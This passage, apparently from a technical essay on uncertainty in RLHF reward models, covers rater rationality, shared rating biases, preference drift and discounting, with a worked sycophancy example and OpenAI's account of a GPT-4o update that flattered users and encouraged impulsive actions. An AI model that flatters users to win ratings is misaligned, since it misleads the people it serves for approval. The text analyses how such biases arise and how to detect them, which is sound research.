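$$\sigma\big(k(x)\,[r(a)-r(b)]\big),$$

where $k(x)$ is the rater's "rationality". They fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and derived confidence intervals for the rewards.

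In one example, two film reviews had estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so the result counted as a tie. The intervals were also used for pessimistic best-of-$n$ sampling, which picks the response with the highest lower limit. Across four selection rules and five values of $n$, the pessimistic version chose better responses in 17 of the 20 combinations, as scored by another reward model.

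These intervals account for the extra uncertainty from estimating each rater's rationality, but they assume that everyone shares the same reward. If 40% of people firmly prefer B, the model can fit their answers only by giving them a negative $k$, which Liu and colleagues interpret as "non-expert or even adversarial behavior". More data would then narrow the interval around the majority's preference. People aged 55 to 64 had higher estimated rationality than the baseline group, which could mean that they judged more carefully or that their tastes were closer to the shared reward.

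### When raters make the same mistake

Random errors average out as ratings accumulate, but errors that people share do not. Suppose an honest response is worth 1.3 and a flattering one 1.0, and flattery adds 0.5 to people's ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the average rating of the flattering response has a standard error of 0.1 after 100 ratings and 0.01 after 10,000. With more ratings, the reward model's uncertainty about the flattering response shrinks, but its estimate settles near 1.5, which is higher than the honest response's 1.3.

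OpenAI had a problem of this kind with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update's changes included an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changes to how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI thought that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings had probably increased the flattery further because they can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so OpenAI's account does not show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

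The checks before release did not catch the model's flattery. Offline tests looked good, but none specifically measured it. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The trial's measures included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped train the model, so a bias in those ratings could affect both the training and the test. OpenAI admitted in an earlier note, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said it planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

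OpenAI does not mention uncertainty estimates in its account, but an accurate estimate of what users would rate highly would not have exposed the problem. Such an estimate also misses errors when raters cannot check what they are rating, as with the robot gripper that only appeared to hold an object. Finding these errors takes other evidence, such as an expert's review or a record of what happened after the user followed the advice.

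Some answers may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered without having an opinion, or formed one on the spot from the wording of the question. In tests on two datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Such a large shift suggests that the inconsistent answers were not just random noise around the others. It does not show that the remaining verdicts were right, because removing raters can also remove a group with different views.

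Consistency checks are also limited because they can show a lasting disagreement without revealing its cause. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both can give the same answers every time. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this kind of disagreement should be addressed by fixing the instructions, whereas real differences in values may call for personalised answers. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

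### When people change during training

Collecting incremental feedback can take weeks or months, and old answers may no longer apply. People may praise an agent less as it improves, as the experiments with the virtual dog showed. The people judging a robot's folding began to care about wrinkles only once it could fold. The group of raters can also change, even if each person's views stay the same.

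Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that long periods of stressful work could change what raters prefer. If the effects are independent and centred on a stable preference, they average out. But if many raters work under the same conditions, the effects may push their answers in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to test this hypothesis but have not yet measured the effect.

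Shared influences also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If the errors in $n$ answers have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the answers are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho=0.05$, 1,000 answers are worth about 20. A reward model that treats them as independent would underestimate its uncertainty by a factor of about seven.

Giving old answers less weight helps an estimate keep up with changing preferences. Suppose 70% of the first 1,000 answers favour A, then tastes change and only 30% of the next 500 do. Averaging all 1,500 gives 57%, far from the current 30%, with a standard error of only 1.3 percentage points. If each new answer instead reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 1%, the estimate is 30%, with a standard error of about 3 points. But if tastes had not changed, this discounting would have made the standard error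 nearly three times as large without improving the estimate. The cut-off that Christiano and colleagues applied to old Atari answers is a simpler way to limit the influence of old data.

In the Bayesian linear head, discounting changes the evidence matrix to

$$H=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma^{\,n-i}d_i d_i^\top ,$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two embeddings in comparison $i$, and $\gamma=0.99$ gives the 1% discount. Take the earlier example of 100 comparisons that differed by 1 in detail. With discounting and $\lambda=1$, the standard deviation for a new pair of this kind is 0.12. If the next 500 questions are about other things, it rises to 0.84. The agent would then have a reason to ask about detail again, which is useful if people's tastes have changed and a waste of their time if they haven't.

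Discounting older answers gives more weight to recent ones, whether they differ because preferences changed, the group of raters changed or the raters were tired. If recent users reward flattery, discounting makes the model adopt their bias sooner. Asking the same people some old questions again would help distinguish these cases. Alternatively, the reward model could take the date as an input, so that it can learn a trend without discarding old answers. Its predictions would still depend on an assumption about whether the trend will continue.

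### Doubt about the training procedure

An ensemble usually repeats one training procedure, so disagreement among its members does not reflect doubt about whether that procedure is right. Nobody has correct labels for what people value, only answers that particular people gave to particular questions under particular conditions. Training resembles communication in that engineers use data, a loss function and a network design to convey what people want, and the same message can have several reasonable interpretations.

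Let $k$ stand for the interpretation. The variance of a reward $r$ then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\mathbb E_k\big[\mathrm{Var}(r\mid k)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_k\big(\mathbb E[r\mid k]\big).$$

An ordinary ensemble estimates the uncertainty within one interpretation of the ratings and leaves out the differences between interpretations. In the flattery example, if ratings measure quality directly, the reward is 1.5 for the flattering response and 1.3 for the honest one. If ratings also include a 0.5 bonus for flattery, the flattering response is worth only 1.0. With equal weight on both interpretations, the flattering response has an average reward of 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.25, however many ratings there are. The honest response, still at 1.3, then ranks higher even without a penalty for uncertainty.

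One could reply that this is ordinary epistemic uncertainty in a model that is too simple. Siththaranjan and colleagues' framework can represent diverse values, multiple criteria and irrational choices as hidden context. A reward model could include variables for the rater, the date and how much the rater likes flattery, and learn a posterior over all of them.

This works for firm disagreement, where repeated questions to identified raters provide the missing evidence, but less well for shared errors. In Liu and colleagues' formula, reversing the sign of every reward and every rater's rationality leaves all the predictions unchanged. The comparisons therefore fit equally well whether people choose what is good for them or what is bad. Liu and colleagues rule out the second possibility by fixing part of the rationality function in advance, a sensible assumption that doesn't come from the comparisons.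 Richer models are also limited to the biases their designers have thought of.

The broader idea does not specify which procedures to consider or how much weight to give each. Without correct labels for human values, nobody can check whether the resulting uncertainty is calibrated. The idea still supports a practical test, which is to train models on different kinds of evidence and see where they disagree. Such differences can be large. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' results, the reward model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer for 52.4% of the jailbreak prompts and the one trained on harmlessness for 3.7%, so they disagreed on at least 48% of the prompts. The comparison was possible only because the dataset recorded which criterion each rater had used.
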